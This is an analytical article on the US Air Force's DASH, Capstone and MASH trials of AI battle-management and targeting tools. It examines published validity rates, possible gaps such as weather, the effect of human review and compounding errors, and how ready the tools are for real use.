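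Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a specific message. DefenseScoop took this as a sign that the Air Force could organize its data better.

Similar problems appeared in software much closer to real use. In November 2025, the 805th Combat Training Squadron ran a separate trial, Capstone 2025, which included Maverick, a Palantir tool that also helps match weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025) reports that the squadron's capstones test near-term tools, while its DASH events explore future concepts.

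Early in the week, operators noticed discrepancies in Maverick's targeting recommendations. In Henley's *Capstone 2025*, Capt. Stephanie Albanese, the experiment's director, says the recommendations became more accurate after operators told the system what to prioritize. The squadron used the same scenario and targets each day and made the environment more complex as the week went on, so easier problems can't explain the improvement. Familiarity might explain some of it, because operators can more easily tell which recommendation suits a target they have seen before.

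Albanese gave no error rate. Finney said in SIGNAL Media's *The ShOC-N Continues To Provide the Rigor* that the detailed analysis of challenges with Palantir's Maven system is in an after-action report, which the squadron considers too sensitive to release.

### Whether DASH 3 left out the weather problem

Henley's examples of white carding in DASH 3 are airfield closures and delays, which wouldn't have exposed the infrared mistake from DASH 2. Easier conditions could therefore partly explain the best tool's 97%.

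There is a reasonable argument against this. Henley says the simulation's limits on weather applied to the whole DASH series, so DASH 2 presumably had them too, yet weather errors still appeared there. The DASH 3 staff could have announced cloud over a target as easily as a closed airfield. Finney also told SIGNAL Media that weather is "perhaps difficult to code against", which suggests it gave some teams trouble.

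The division of work between the trials may matter more than the simulation. Choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day is a mistake in matching effectors to targets, and in DASH 3 the planner officially started with the weapon already chosen. Weather could still spoil the supporting parts of a plan, for instance if it relied on an aircraft's camera to confirm the strike.

The public record does not show whether DASH 3 removed this source of error. To settle this, the Air Force would have to publish how many of the problems included weather that could ruin an otherwise good plan, and how both sides scored on them. If a quarter of a tool's plans faced such weather and the tool failed to account for it in half of those, its validity rate would fall from 97% to about 85%. People would lose points too, but perhaps fewer, because air battle managers normally consider weather when they choose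 a weapon.

### People with AI and AI alone

The first two DASH events compared people using AI with people working without it, and the final demonstrations in DASH 2 did so on speed, quantity and quality, according to the Department of War. The DASH 3 headline instead compares people's plans with a machine's.

This change is smaller than it looks, because the quality results from the earlier events were also mainly about the software. Cannon reported a seven-fold reduction in decision time for the human-machine team, but the valid solutions, and the errors Cannon compared with people's, came from the machines. Ohlund's error rates for DASH 2 were also for software. So although the Air Force measured quality for crews with AI at least once, it has not published a validity rate for such a crew from any of the five trials.

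The program most needs that number because it wants to build a team of people and AI. Finney told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". The tool's validity rate doesn't show how well the team would do, because that also depends on how well people check plans and what they do after rejecting one.

Suppose an operator rejects 80% of a tool's bad plans but also, by mistake, 20% of its good ones. After rejecting a plan, the crew can write its own replacement, which is valid 48% of the time, or keep going through the tool's other plans until one passes the check. These are the resulting validity rates:

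| Tool alone | Crew writes its own replacement | Crew takes another of the tool's plans |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 90% |
| 97% | 88% | 99% |

With the weaker tool, the human check helps whether the crew replaces a rejected plan with its own or with the tool's next one. With the stronger tool, a crew that writes its own replacements does worse than the tool alone, because it throws out about 19 good plans in every 100 to get rid of two or three bad ones. A crew with the same skill at checking improves the result if it uses the tool's next plan instead.

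The 80% and 20% are invented, and the calculation treats the tool's mistakes as independent. If every plan for a problem has the same flaw, moving to the next one won't help. Real operators may also check plans less well than the calculation assumes. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's experiment with intelligence reports, when an AI assistant gave wrong advice, people did much worse with it than without it. But people could repair a flawed plan instead of rejecting it, as Nguyen's remarks about "a solid starting point" suggest they would.

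### What the 2026 trials add

MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, linked the three decisions that the 2025 events had tested one at a time. The tools in each simulation came from different teams. The Air Force Research Laboratory built an "orchestrator", a program that passed data between the tools, according to DefenseScoop.

Linking the decisions lets an early mistake affect later ones. Suppose mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. If a matching tool is right 90% of the time and a planning tool 97% of the time, about 87% of plans will be sound at both steps. If the matching tool is right only 70% of the time, that falls to about 68%. In MASH, planners could be given the infrared weapon that DASH 3 may have kept from them. But a planning tool might also expose a bad match, for example by finding that the aircraft can't reach its target.

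A validity rate from MASH would therefore be better evidence about practical use than any rate from 2025, but there isn't one. The closest available evidence is a comment from Frost, who led the laboratory's work on MASH. Frost told Henley that there was "a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of courses of action submitted" in the second week. Frost credited the developers, who sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to the operators' comments. The crews had also had a week's practice by then, which may explain part of the increase. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the early trends "strongly mirror our previous successes", but the trend Ohlund named was faster decisions, not validity.

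MASH also included Guardians, as members of the Space Force are called. One was 1st Lt. Abby Warner of an electromagnetic warfare squadron, whose specialty covers the kind of problem that at least one DASH 3 participant had no experience with. The Air Force presented the Guardians' participation as a step toward joint operations, and it could also help explain the 48%. If mixed crews without AI scored much higher than the DASH 3 crews on similar problems, missing expertise would account for a good part of the original gap.

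The operators in MASH also served as what Henley calls "expert evaluators", who were supposed to stress the tools' decision logic and find its limitations. Henley doesn't list the limitations they found.

In the July 2026 DASH, a Guardian led the crew. The companies built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Henley's July 23 photograph. The trial again compared runs with and without the tools, which is the right way to measure a team, but the official account, published in September, gives no validity or error rates.

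On workload, Frost told Henley that Airmen and Guardians face the same mental demands, and that a well-designed human-machine team can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes the evidence as workload data, drawn partly from analysis by the 711th Human Performance Wing. Neither account gives a number.

Lower workload helps a crew facing several problems at once, but it can't replace a measure of quality. Operators may have attention to spare because the tool works well or because they have stopped checking its output. Error rates from the same runs would help distinguish the two.

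Future scores may be harder to compare with the 97%, even if the Air Force publishes them. Ohlund told Henley that the experiments are moving toward ambiguous problems in which operators must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Plans for such problems are hard to grade as pass or fail, because two experienced officers could reject each other's plans for good reasons.

### Readiness for use

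Ohlund told Breaking Defense in January 2026 that none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3, including the one with the 97% result, was ready for planning staffs to use.

A few weeks later Ohlund sounded more positive. *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* (Osborn, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying the 2025 series was meant to find out whether AI was ready, whether industry had usable tools or how much more development they needed, and how good the AI was. Ohlund said "all of the hypotheses" had turned out to be true, to varying degrees. This is hard to reconcile with the January statement unless "ready" has two meanings. Ohlund probably meant that the technology can do this kind of work, but the DASH 3 programs still need development.

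Part of that development is moving the software onto the classified networks where crews do their real planning. Lt. Col. Corey Ellsworth of the cross-functional team told Henley that the July 2026 framework was built so that a tool could move to those networks once the team had validated it. Henley's article doesn't name a tool that has moved this way.

Even a finished version of the best DASH 3 tool would do only one of the 13 steps that lead to an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, each with 97% reliability, and any uncaught mistake spoiled the plan, about 67% of plans would be sound without people correcting them.
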